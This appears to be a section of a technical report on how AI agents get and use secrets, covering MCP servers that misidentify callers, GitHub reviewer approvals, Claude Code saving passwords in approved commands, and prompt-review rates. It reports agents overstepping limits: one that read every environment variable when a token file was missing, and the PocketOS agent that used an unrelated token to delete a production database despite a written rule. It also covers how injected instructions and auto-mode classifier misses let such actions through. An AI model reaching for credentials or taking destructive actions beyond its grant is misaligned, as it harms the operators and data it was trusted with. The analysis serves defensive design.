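*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a design in which the owner of the data sets the maximum permissions and the agent's builder can only narrow them. CapSeal could work similarly, with the operator setting a maximum for each secret and the agent requesting less than that for each task. A hijacked agent could then ask for the full maximum but no more.

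Language models can make the drafting much cheaper. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 written policies into rules for operating-system actions in 34 minutes, at $0.028 per policy, compared with an estimated $11 per rule for a software engineer. All the rules compiled, but rules that compile can still be wrong. Two model-based agents cross-checked every policy, and people reviewed a random sample of 100. About two thirds of the clauses only notify someone when an action happens, so a mistake in them would do less harm than one in a rule that controls a payment key.

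Other results are mixed:

- Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had one model draft policies and another criticise them. On a medical benchmark, the results covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules.
- Wang and colleagues cite a recall of 70.96% for the rule generator in a system called AgentSpec, which means that it missed almost 30% of the necessary constraints.
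- Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, skip written rules and match each user request to the most relevant permissions, which they then put in a macaroon. The match was perfect for about 90% of requests and took under 20 milliseconds, but the other 10% or so are too many for unattended use with payments.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that strict enforcement guarantees only that the agent follows the policy it was given, and that most systems that translate natural language into policies rely on an unvalidated model call. For CapSeal, it would be safer to draft the schemas from a service's published documentation before the agent starts work and have the operator review them, because a model that drafts them during the task may already have read an attacker's instructions.

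Operators don't need the same level of detail for every action. A refund has few fields and costs money when it goes wrong, so a strict schema is worth the effort. With a chat request, most of the risk is in the free text, and restricting the host and path provides most of the benefit for much less work.

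## MCP servers that do not check which caller is using a secret

Many MCP servers never check who is calling them, whereas CapSeal's broker uses the operating system to identify the calling process. A correct manifest doesn't make up for the missing check, because it grants a secret to a server that several agents or people may be able to call.

### One sign-in, two callers

Suppose a company runs a single MCP server for Slack on its internal network. Its manifest lists one secret, a Slack token, and one destination, and the operator has approved both.

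1. Anna from human resources connects her agent. The server sends her to Slack to sign in, and Slack issues a token for her account.
2. The server stores the token so that Anna doesn't have to sign in again.
3. Ben's agent calls the same server and asks it to search for messages about salaries.
4. The server finds a stored token, adds it to the request and returns messages from Anna's private channels.

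Slack received a valid request from Anna's account and will log it under her name. Ben never saw the token, and the runtime enforced the whole manifest. He only asked his agent a question and may not have meant to read Anna's messages. The server has become a confused deputy, and anyone else who can reach its address can use it the same way.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a study from March 2026, calls this problem "caller identity confusion". Its examples include a public Slack server and a server for Amazon cloud costs. Both authenticate once at start-up with highly privileged credentials and reuse them for every call.

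The researchers blame the way developers build servers, not the protocol. An ordinary web application can identify the user who has signed in. With MCP, a language model sits between the user and the server, and developers can't rely on it to pass on the user's identity, so they often get authorisation once and keep it. According to Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, requests now carry some information about the client, such as the name `my-app`, but the client writes this name itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity.

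### How many servers have the problem

The researchers describe three ways in which servers handle authorisation. Some accept every call without checking it. Others get authorisation once, store the result and use it for all later calls, whoever makes them. A smaller number tie authorisation to the caller and request it again for each new caller. This third approach would have kept Ben out of Anna's messages.

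To measure this, they took 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two existing datasets, MCPCollection and MCPZoo. They built a program, MCPAuthChecker, that analyses each server in three stages:

1. It finds the point where a request to call a tool starts running the server's code.
2. It follows the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and looks for authorisation checks along the way.
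3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, it runs the server and calls the tool. If the call succeeds without an authorisation failure, it concludes that the tool works under whatever authorisation the server already has.

The program classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. The paper breaks these down by category of server, and adding up the categories gives these totals:

| What the code does | Servers |
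|---|---|
| Performs no authorisation check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, then reuses the stored result | 242 |
| Checks at run time, but incompletely or using shared state in memory | 1,639 |

The class totals add up to more than the 2,846 insecure servers because some servers fall into several classes. The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 in neither group. About 53% of the servers labeled secure or insecure are insecure.

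Only 242 servers match the plain version of the Slack example, although the paper describes caching as the more prevalent pattern. Some of the 1,639 servers with incomplete checks probably have the same problem. The 1,279 servers with no check are open to everyone. This may be worse, but it is a simpler mistake than confusing one caller with another.

Among servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 34.8% were secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer, though the more popular group had only about 66 servers.

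The program also misses some authorisation checks, which presumably makes some secure servers look insecure. In a sample of 100 projects, it detected 92.3% of the authorisation in Python code and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. It also can't detect protection outside the code, such as a company gateway that checks callers before they reach the server. The paper doesn't describe a test in which one client authorises a server and a different client then calls it, which would demonstrate the confusion directly.

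A missing caller check matters only if someone other than the intended user can call the server. Many MCP servers run on one person's computer and take calls only from the program that started them, so the missing check may be harmless until someone puts the server on a network.

The researchers examined 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP and confirmed by hand that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of these flaws, developers had fixed a third, and the other five were going through disclosure. The researchers tested only on their own machines, so the study doesn't show how many live servers an attacker could exploit.

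For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 28,715 candidate addresses through search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting, and identified 7,973 working servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database.

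Another 29% of the live servers relied on a static token or API key. This keeps strangers out, but if a whole team shares one key, the server still can't tell which team member is calling.

### What the specification requires

Authorisation is optional in MCP. It was optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the version in force when the study of caller confusion appeared, and it remains so in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers that a client starts on the same machine should take their credentials from the environment. Servers that support authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification's OAuth rules, which are fairly strict:

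- The client has to send a token with every request.
- The server has to check that the token was issued for that particular server, so a token for the weather server doesn't work at the billing server.
- The server must not forward the client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from the other service's own authorisation server.

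The Slack example therefore involves two tokens, one that proves to the MCP server that Ben is calling and one that gives the server access to a Slack account. The rules explain in detail how to check Ben's token but are much less explicit about whose Slack token the server should use next. A server could verify Ben correctly and then search Slack as Anna. That would break the specification's requirement that servers return no data to unauthorised parties, but developers have to work out how to meet that requirement.

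The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated MCP, divides the work in a similar way. The authorisation server establishes who the caller is and what they were granted, and the MCP server decides whether its own policy allows the call.

An attacker can also exploit one person's consent before any tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that uses the same client ID with an outside service for all its users. After Anna approves the connection once, the service stores a cookie in her browser recording her consent. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Anna a link. When she clicks it, the service recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then act as Anna. To prevent this, the MCP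 server has to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and ask for the user's consent to any new one.

### Who can use a token and what it can do

An OAuth token can have scopes, which are permissions such as `files:read` and `files:write`. The service checks them when a request arrives. If a client tries to write a file with a token that has only `files:read`, the service should return a 403 error that names the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve a new token with more scopes, which is called step-up authorisation.

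Tokens can end up broader than this suggests. During step-up, the client requests its earlier scopes as well as the new one, so its token tends to gain permissions over a long task. If the server doesn't specify at the start which scope it needs, the client requests every scope that the server lists. Model Context Protocol warns that a server that lists all its scopes can leave the client with a token for `admin:*`.

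A token's scopes limit what anyone holding it can do, while a per-secret grant limits which tool can use it. If a thief copies the token, the service still enforces its scopes, but the operator's runtime can no longer enforce the grant.

Suppose an operator has a tool that looks up colleagues' phone numbers in the company's user directory. The directory's administrator already has a token, so the operator grants the tool that token by its exact name, and only for the directory's address.

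| | Administrator's token | Token that can only read phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool can use it | Any tool can reset passwords | Any tool can look up numbers |
| Only the directory tool can use it | The directory tool can reset passwords | The directory tool can look up numbers |

The operator is in the bottom left cell. The grant usefully keeps the weather tool away from the token, but a compromised directory tool could still reset the finance director's password or create a new administrator account. Restricting the destination wouldn't help, because these requests go to the same address as the phone lookups. If the directory tool runs on a shared server that doesn't check its callers, anyone who can reach the server can use whatever administrator powers the tool exposes.

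### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy for caller confusion is to give each user a separate token. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends authenticating each user and limiting what each one is authorised to do. The server would store Anna's Slack token under her identity and use it only for requests that carry proof they come from her. If Ben hadn't connected his own account, the server would ask him to sign in. Slack's logs would then show who searched for what. Developers can still get this separation wrong. The same paper mentions a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project management company, that exposed data across customers' accounts.

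*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* proposes tying the token, the caller and the connection together in a session when a client first connects. The sample code compares a stored client ID with a name that the caller supplies, so an attacker who knew the name would pass the check unless something else verified it. The proposal also needs updating because the July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening exchange and the protocol's sessions. Servers that need to remember something between requests now issue an identifier, such as a shopping cart number. MCP forbids them from treating possession of the identifier as authentication, and recommends storing it with a user ID taken from the verified token.

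Short lifetimes protect well against theft because a copied token soon stops working, and the Model Context Protocol recommends them for access tokens. But they do little about caller confusion. If the server holds a refresh token, it can renew Anna's access without involving her, and Ben's agent can keep using that access. Short lifetimes are also less convenient for long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges along the way.

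Another proposal, *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), ties permissions to a particular version of a tool. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's description, input format, version and required permissions, often as OAuth scopes. The client verifies the signature and stores a hash of what the user approved. If the definition changes, even under the same version number, the client asks for approval again.

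ETDI addresses tools that turn malicious after approval. In one example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool starts uploading financial documents without changing its version number. A tool's definition can also include a hash of the backend interface the tool uses, so a change to that interface would trigger a new approval. Like SchemaCaps, though, ETDI can't detect new behaviour if the definition and the interface stay the same. The signature identifies the tool's provider, so the server still needs a separate check on the caller.

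The server can combine these pieces in a check at each call. For Ben's search, it would verify his token, confirm that the token allows searching, and select the Slack token that belongs to him. Bhatt and colleagues would add a policy engine, a program that also considers circumstances such as the time, the location and earlier actions. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists relying on a token's scopes alone, without the server's own authorisation logic, as a common mistake. Like CapSeal's handles, these checks do not stop an injected instruction in Anna's own agent.

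### Practical objections

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The flaws varied in severity, and the result may not apply to all 2,428 servers with OAuth, because these 119 were the only ones they could test. It still suggests that a small team should use a well-tested library or gateway instead of writing its own authorisation code.

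Separate tokens also don't suit every task. No user is present to sign in when a nightly report runs, and a team may want its bot to post from a shared account. When a credential is shared deliberately like this, the operator should give it only the permissions that every caller is meant to have. For a server that only one person can reach, checking the caller adds work for little benefit.

The hardest objection to answer is that some services offer only broad keys. If a service issues one key for the whole account, the operator can't get a read-only version, and someone has to replace the key regularly to keep its lifetime short. A broker like CapSeal can still restrict such a key, but if users have different rights, it would have to know which user is behind each request.

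If a service issues a key to each person, each user can run their own copy of the MCP server with only their own key in its environment. This takes less work than using OAuth. Ben then couldn't use Anna's key, provided that his account can't read her files or reach her copy of the server.

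## Operator approval: GitHub environments and Claude Code prompts

Someone has to approve every grant, and a careless approval can undermine even a well-designed system. In GitHub Actions, a reviewer releases a stored set of secrets to one job. In Claude Code, the user instead approves the agent's commands as they come up, and some of those commands have a secret written into them.

### Secrets that wait for a reviewer

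GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for a code repository, such as testing a program or deploying it to a server. A repository can have environments, which are named groups of settings such as `production`, not environment variables. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that an environment can hold its own secrets, which are available only to jobs that name the environment. If the environment has required reviewers, a job can't get the environment's secrets until one of them approves.

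Suppose an agent has changed a shop's website and starts a job to deploy the new version:

1. The job names the `production` environment, which holds the deployment token.
2. GitHub pauses the job and notifies the reviewers. The shop can list up to six people or teams.
3. One reviewer approves or rejects the job. GitHub doesn't require a second opinion.
4. After an approval, the job starts and, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, can access any secret in the environment. After a rejection, the workflow fails.

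GitHub enforces the wait, so an injected instruction can't get around it just by misleading the model. But GitHub also accepts reviews through its API, so an agent that holds a reviewer's token might approve its own job. An optional setting stops whoever started a job from approving it, which would block an agent that tried to do both from the same account. Administrators can bypass the rules by default, and an operator whose agent uses an administrator's account should turn that off.

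The reviewer approves a whole job rather than individual secrets, so if `production` also holds the shop's payment key, approving the job releases both that key and the deployment token. Giving each secret its own environment would be closer to a per-secret grant, but it would take more setup and probably more reviews.

Once the job has started, the approval doesn't limit which code inside the job can use the secrets. Microsoft found an example in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. The action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux exposes a process's environment variables, and read the workflow's Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to such sensitive files in Claude Code version 2.1.128. GitHub also warns that jobs on an organisation's own machines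 don't run in an isolated container, even if they use GitHub environments.

On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories, so many small teams can't use them for private code.

According to Condukt's documentation, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, works in a temporary development environment to which users attach secrets from GitHub Actions. The operator chooses these secrets during setup, before the agent has a task, so the choice is a standing approval for whatever the agent later does with them.

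### "Yes, and don't ask again"

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. According to Anthropic's documentation, some read-only commands run without a prompt, including `cat`, which prints a file. The agent can therefore presumably read the passwords in a project's `.env` file without the user's approval, unless the operator has added a rule against it.

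*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how approving a command can leave a password on disk. A developer asks the agent to check a test database. The database requires a password, so the agent proposes a command that begins with `PGPASSWORD=` and the password from the project's configuration. The developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves the command verbatim, with the password in plain text, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.

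To keep the file private, Claude Code configures Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore it. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this instruction is in the developer's personal Git settings, not in the project. A colleague who copies the project therefore doesn't get this protection.

### The saved approvals on GitHub

On 7 November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a search of public GitHub repositories for this file. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1.1% of the copies (1,122) contained real secrets, with 1,379 different secrets in total. These included 379 database passwords, 122 administrative keys for the database service Supabase, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

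The larger figure in many headlines, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, includes secrets from these copies, older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chats with agents. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

The risk grows as approvals accumulate. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the problem with two current models, so the cause is how Claude Code saves approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote the whole command to such a file by default.

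Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, and the security company Lakera measured it in April 2026 by scanning about 46,500 packages in the npm registry. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 packages contained the settings file and that 33 of the files held live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher share than on GitHub. The difference may be because people who publish packages use the tool more heavily, or because the two companies counted differently.

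Ordinary secret scanners miss many of these leaks. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while both missed 215. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for known key formats, and a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. IronClaw's leak detector has the same weakness.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saves. He said his team would test two fixes, a basic secret scanner and a change to make auto mode catch such commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. When a reader pointed out that the same leak could occur in auto mode, Cherny replied "Yeah good catch". Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*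 reports that Anthropic had published no formal statement and given no date for either fix.

Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in, because when Claude Code creates the file, it also makes Git ignore it. But Apiiro found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories where the current file held a real secret, Claude co-authored the commit (the saved set of changes) that altered the file. This is hard to reconcile with Cherny's argument, since the agent often helped to publish the files even if people created them.

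### Approving a command or a secret

The developer in Cornelißen's example meant to let the agent check a test database, but Claude Code recorded permission to run one exact command. A per-secret grant would record only the password's name, the tool and the database it is for.

If the developer changes the password, the saved command no longer matches the one the agent needs to run, so Claude Code prompts for approval again, and the old password stays in the file. Deleting the rule doesn't remove the agent's access to the password, which it may still be able to read in the project's configuration.

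A command can also use a secret that its text doesn't mention. GitLab's example settings file allows `npm test` with any arguments. That command runs whatever test script the project defines, and the script can read every variable in its environment. A user who approves the command sees only `npm test`, which looks harmless. The agent can later edit the script, and the approval still applies.

Apiiro advised developers to refer to secrets through environment variables and to approve patterns rather than exact commands. Both keep the password out of the file, but neither gives the user a narrow grant:

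| What the user approves | Does the file contain the password? | What the approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command, with the password in it | Yes | That command |
| A pattern that matches any `psql` command | No | Any database command, including deletions |
| The exact command, with a variable's name in it | No | That command, though other commands may be able to read the variable |
| A grant of the named password to a database tool, for one server | No | Whatever the tool can do on that server |

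The variable is the best choice for someone using Claude Code today, but it makes the password an ambient credential. Only the last row describes a decision about the secret, and that decision needs a runtime that can enforce it.

Anyone who has already published the file has to replace the credentials in it, because they stay in the repository's history even after the file is deleted. GitLab recommends that operators add the file's name to each project's ignore list and set the server to reject any attempt to add the file.

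### When to ask

An operator can approve access when installing a tool, when first using it, at each use, or when an update asks for more.

| Moment | Example | What the person still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Samuel lists a plugin's permissions | How the plugin will use them |
| First use | Claude Code asks whether to trust a new codebase or MCP server | What later tasks will involve |
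| Each use | GitHub holds a job until a reviewer approves | What all the code in the job does |
| Update | clawft lists permissions that the new version adds | Whether code under the old permissions has changed |

AgentBound shows consent dialogs when a server starts, and CapSeal's broker can request further approval before it issues a handle. Three small projects, Samuel, clawft and Scarab, illustrate the choices involved, but their documentation only describes their designs and isn't evidence that those designs help people make better decisions.

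Samuel prompts users for approval when they install a plugin. The sample plugin in the documentation requests permission to read the workspace, write to one folder, contact Notion (a note-taking service) and run Notion's command-line program. Samuel grants the first permission automatically because reading the workspace is classed as safe. It then shows one prompt for the other three, "Grant all risky capabilities?", and the user can accept them all, cancel the installation or ask for details. According to Samuel's *Capabilities*, the details come from the plugin's manifest, so the plugin's author writes the reasons for trusting the plugin.

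None of Samuel's permissions names a secret. If the workspace contains a `.env` file, the sample plugin may be able to read it under the permission the user was never asked about. It could then send the contents to an attacker's Notion account under a permission the user accepted for another reason.

If no user is present and a Samuel plugin needs a risky permission, installation fails unless the operator has explicitly accepted all such permissions in advance. By contrast, Claude Code generally skips its trust question for new codebases and MCP servers when it runs non-interactively, according to Anthropic's documentation.

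Scarab comes much closer to a per-secret grant. Its manifest lists secrets by name, and the agent writes a placeholder such as `{{secret:openai-key}}` where the value should go. According to Scarab's *Using Secrets in Agents*, the runtime fills in the value only after checking that the agent has permission for that name and that an active pre-approval matches the secret, the tool and the destination host. The operator can therefore approve once and not be prompted again for each matching call. If no pre-approval matches, the call fails with an error that explains why.

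The pre-approval doesn't limit what a tool does with a secret, so a tool that has a payment key for reading invoices could also issue refunds. Scarab can also put a secret in a variable for a shell script. The script can then read the secret, and the host check has little to compare because the destination is only in the script's code.

clawft's plugin library deals with updates. It compares the permissions that the user approved with those that the new version requests, and lists any additional hosts, file paths, environment variables or shell access. Suppose a plugin has approval for the variable `MY_API_KEY` and the host `api.example.com`, and an update adds `API_KEY`. The comparison returns only the new variable, so the user doesn't have to reread the whole list. Samuel also asks again when an update adds permissions.

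The comparison treats each list separately, so it hides some of what changes. If the update instead adds the host `cdn.example.com`, the user sees only a new host. But the plugin already has a key, so the user is also deciding whether `MY_API_KEY` can be sent to that host. The comparison also matches entries literally, so a user who has approved all hosts with `*` would see a named host listed as new, although the plugin could already contact it. An update that changes the code but not the permissions produces an empty list, the same gap as in SchemaCaps and ETDI.

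### How closely people read prompts

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the whole list at installation and the user had to accept all of it, much as in Samuel.

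The largest published figures for agents come from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user may reject a plan over its design rather than its safety.

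Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

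Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own at stake. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let more than half through. The ironPeak blogger, who found secrets in his own committed settings file, had the same habit and recalls looking at each command "for half a second" before allowing it.

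The classifier's record is also weaker outside the experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. For example, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the history of the code. Similarly, when a person approves a command without thinking about the secret in it, the command can do more than they meant to allow.

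### Frequent prompts or standing approval

Asking for approval each time makes sense when the decision depends on the circumstances. A 480-dollar refund may be right for one customer and wrong for another, and a rule written in advance can't cover both cases correctly. A mistaken approval also costs only one refund. GitHub's reviewers suit this kind of decision because deployments are fairly rare and the reviewer can be someone other than the person who wants the job finished.

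Frequent prompts use up the operator's attention and stop work until someone answers. A report that runs at three in the morning can't wait for approval, and in an older version of GitHub Enterprise Server, a job failed if nobody approved it within 30 days. Standing approval avoids these interruptions and applies the same rule even when the operator is tired.

People who get too many prompts find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Many have also written very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Strict prompting can therefore protect people less than moderate prompting.

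Auto mode removes most of the interruptions and ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, including sending secrets to an outside address. Auto mode is a sensible replacement for prompts that nobody reads, but it relies on a model's judgement of each action, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

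Standing approval can be narrow. For the example assistant with four tools, the operator could approve the five pairs of tool and secret once, each with its destination, and the runtime would refuse everything else. After that, the operator would see a prompt only for a refund above some limit or when an update required a new secret or destination, perhaps a few times a week.

This seems better than either extreme, although people can't be relied on to read the remaining prompts carefully. Anthropic's testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A prompt works best as an extra check on actions that the runtime has already limited to one secret and one destination.

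### What a prompt should show

A prompt for the billing tool might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Billing tool, version 2.3 | Another tool may have no reason to use the key |
| Secret | `payments_refund_key`, for the shop's main account | The name shows what is at risk without exposing the value |
| Destination | `api.payments.example` | A familiar key going to an unfamiliar address is a warning sign |
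| Action | Refund 480 dollars on order 1182 | The same key might also change bank details |
| Duration | This refund only | "Always" is a much larger decision |
| Explanation, written by the model | "The customer was charged twice" | The operator should check this before relying on it |

The runtime should fill in the first five fields from the request it is about to send. If the model writes them, an injected instruction can make a transfer to an attacker look like a routine refund. Text from a tool's author, such as the reasons in Samuel's prompt, can mislead in the same way, so it should be labeled with the author's name.

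Anthropic's work on its classifier supports keeping the model's explanation separate. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own comments, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included both those comments and tool output, the classifier did worse on the test of unwanted actions. A person may need some explanation to understand a request, so removing it altogether would probably go too far, but the prompt should clearly show that the explanation came from the model.

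When a tool is updated, the prompt should show what has changed and how the change affects the secrets the tool already has. For example, "This version can also send `MY_API_KEY` to `cdn.example.com`" is more informative than a new entry in a list of hosts.

The runtime can fill in these fields only if it controls how the secret is used. Scarab and CapSeal can name the secret and the destination of a web request because the runtime or broker adds the secret to the request. Claude Code can't do this reliably for a shell command, which may start other programs that read any variable and contact any address. An accurate prompt for `npm test` in a shared environment would have to list every secret in that environment and give the destination as "anywhere".

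## What agents do when a secret is missing or refused

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described a coding assistant that a quality assurance engineer had asked to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to the one secret it needed, a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

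Then the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It read all of the computer's environment variables, exposing more passwords and tokens, instead of stopping or asking for the token. Afterward, it wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The assistant started searching because a file was missing, without anyone having refused it anything, and the shared environment held many secrets it could find. With a per-secret grant, the runtime would have supplied the GitLab token from its own store, so the assistant wouldn't have needed the file.

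In NordLayer's second incident, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The idea came from the employee, although TechRadar presents the incident as an agent bypassing company restrictions. The block applied only to the MCP connection, and Confluence still accepted the API token.

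NordLayer sells security software, and its AI Scout product observed the sessions. The published account names neither the companies nor the assistants, and TechRadar quotes nobody outside NordLayer, so outsiders can't confirm the details. The first incident is still plausible because Anthropic describes nearly the same behavior in its own incident log, where an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic published the example to promote a feature that blocks such searches, but it also admitted a fault in its own agent.

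### Four possible replies

Suppose a coding assistant asks for `GITLAB_TOKEN` and the operator hasn't granted it. The runtime can reply in four ways:

| Reply | What the model learns | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A rule blocks this secret | The step fails, with a clear reason |
| Report the secret as absent | Nothing about whether it exists | The step fails, apparently because of a setup fault |
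| Ask the operator | The operator's decision | Work pauses until someone answers |
| Offer a tool that needs no secret from the model | Which actions are available | Work continues within the tool's limits |

A refusal can reveal that a secret exists, which helps a malicious plugin that is guessing names. The runtime can avoid this by giving the same reply for every name the plugin has no grant for, such as "You have no grant for `GITLAB_TOKEN`", whether or not the secret exists.

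Reporting a refused secret as missing hides just as much as an access-denied error, but it misleads the operator, who may store the secret again or look for a fault that doesn't exist. IronClaw's documentation describes both an `AccessDenied` error and a function that returns false whether a secret is missing or not granted. The runtime should log the real reason, whatever response the model receives. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no logs for non-human accounts.

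Telling an agent that a secret is missing may also encourage it to look for the secret elsewhere. Coding agents spend much of their time fixing setup faults, and a missing token looks like one. A clear refusal might discourage the search, but this is a guess, because the NordLayer and Anthropic examples don't compare the two responses.

Asking the operator makes sense when a person has information the runtime lacks, such as whether tonight's task needs production access, but it has the same drawbacks as other frequent prompts. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user to decide only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

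The fourth reply is usually best if a suitable tool exists. The assistant that wanted `GITLAB_TOKEN` could call a review tool, and the runtime would add the token to the tool's request. Some tasks, such as reading a public repository, need no secret. Jason Meller of 1Password, speaking about developers, told Help Net Security that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing". This seems equally true of agents, which will often try to finish the task some other way when the secure way is hard.

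These replies can be combined. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block, so it can usually continue after one retry if the refusal was a mistake. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Refusals are still fairly common per session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one.

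### Why the model can't enforce the refusal

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had written rules for its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*), the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

According to Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'*, the agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

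Railway confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and sent an authenticated request, which Railway's API carried out. Railway and PocketOS disagreed about who was at fault, so their agreement on what happened is fairly good evidence. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS founder Jer Crane saying three months of reservations were gone, but Railway later recovered the data.

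When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, although news reports called this one a confession. The quotation does suggest that the rule was in the agent's context and didn't prevent the deletion.

A written rule is text that the model reads, and no program checks the model's next action against it. Rules can still help a great deal. In the benchmark described earlier, Claude Code took far more unrequested actions when the prompt didn't state the authorised scope. But operators also need protection for the rare case when the model ignores the rule, since a single deletion can do serious damage. Meller reports that in 1Password's tests, models were nearly perfect at recognising phishing, but "recognition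 doesn't make an agent stop in the middle of a task".

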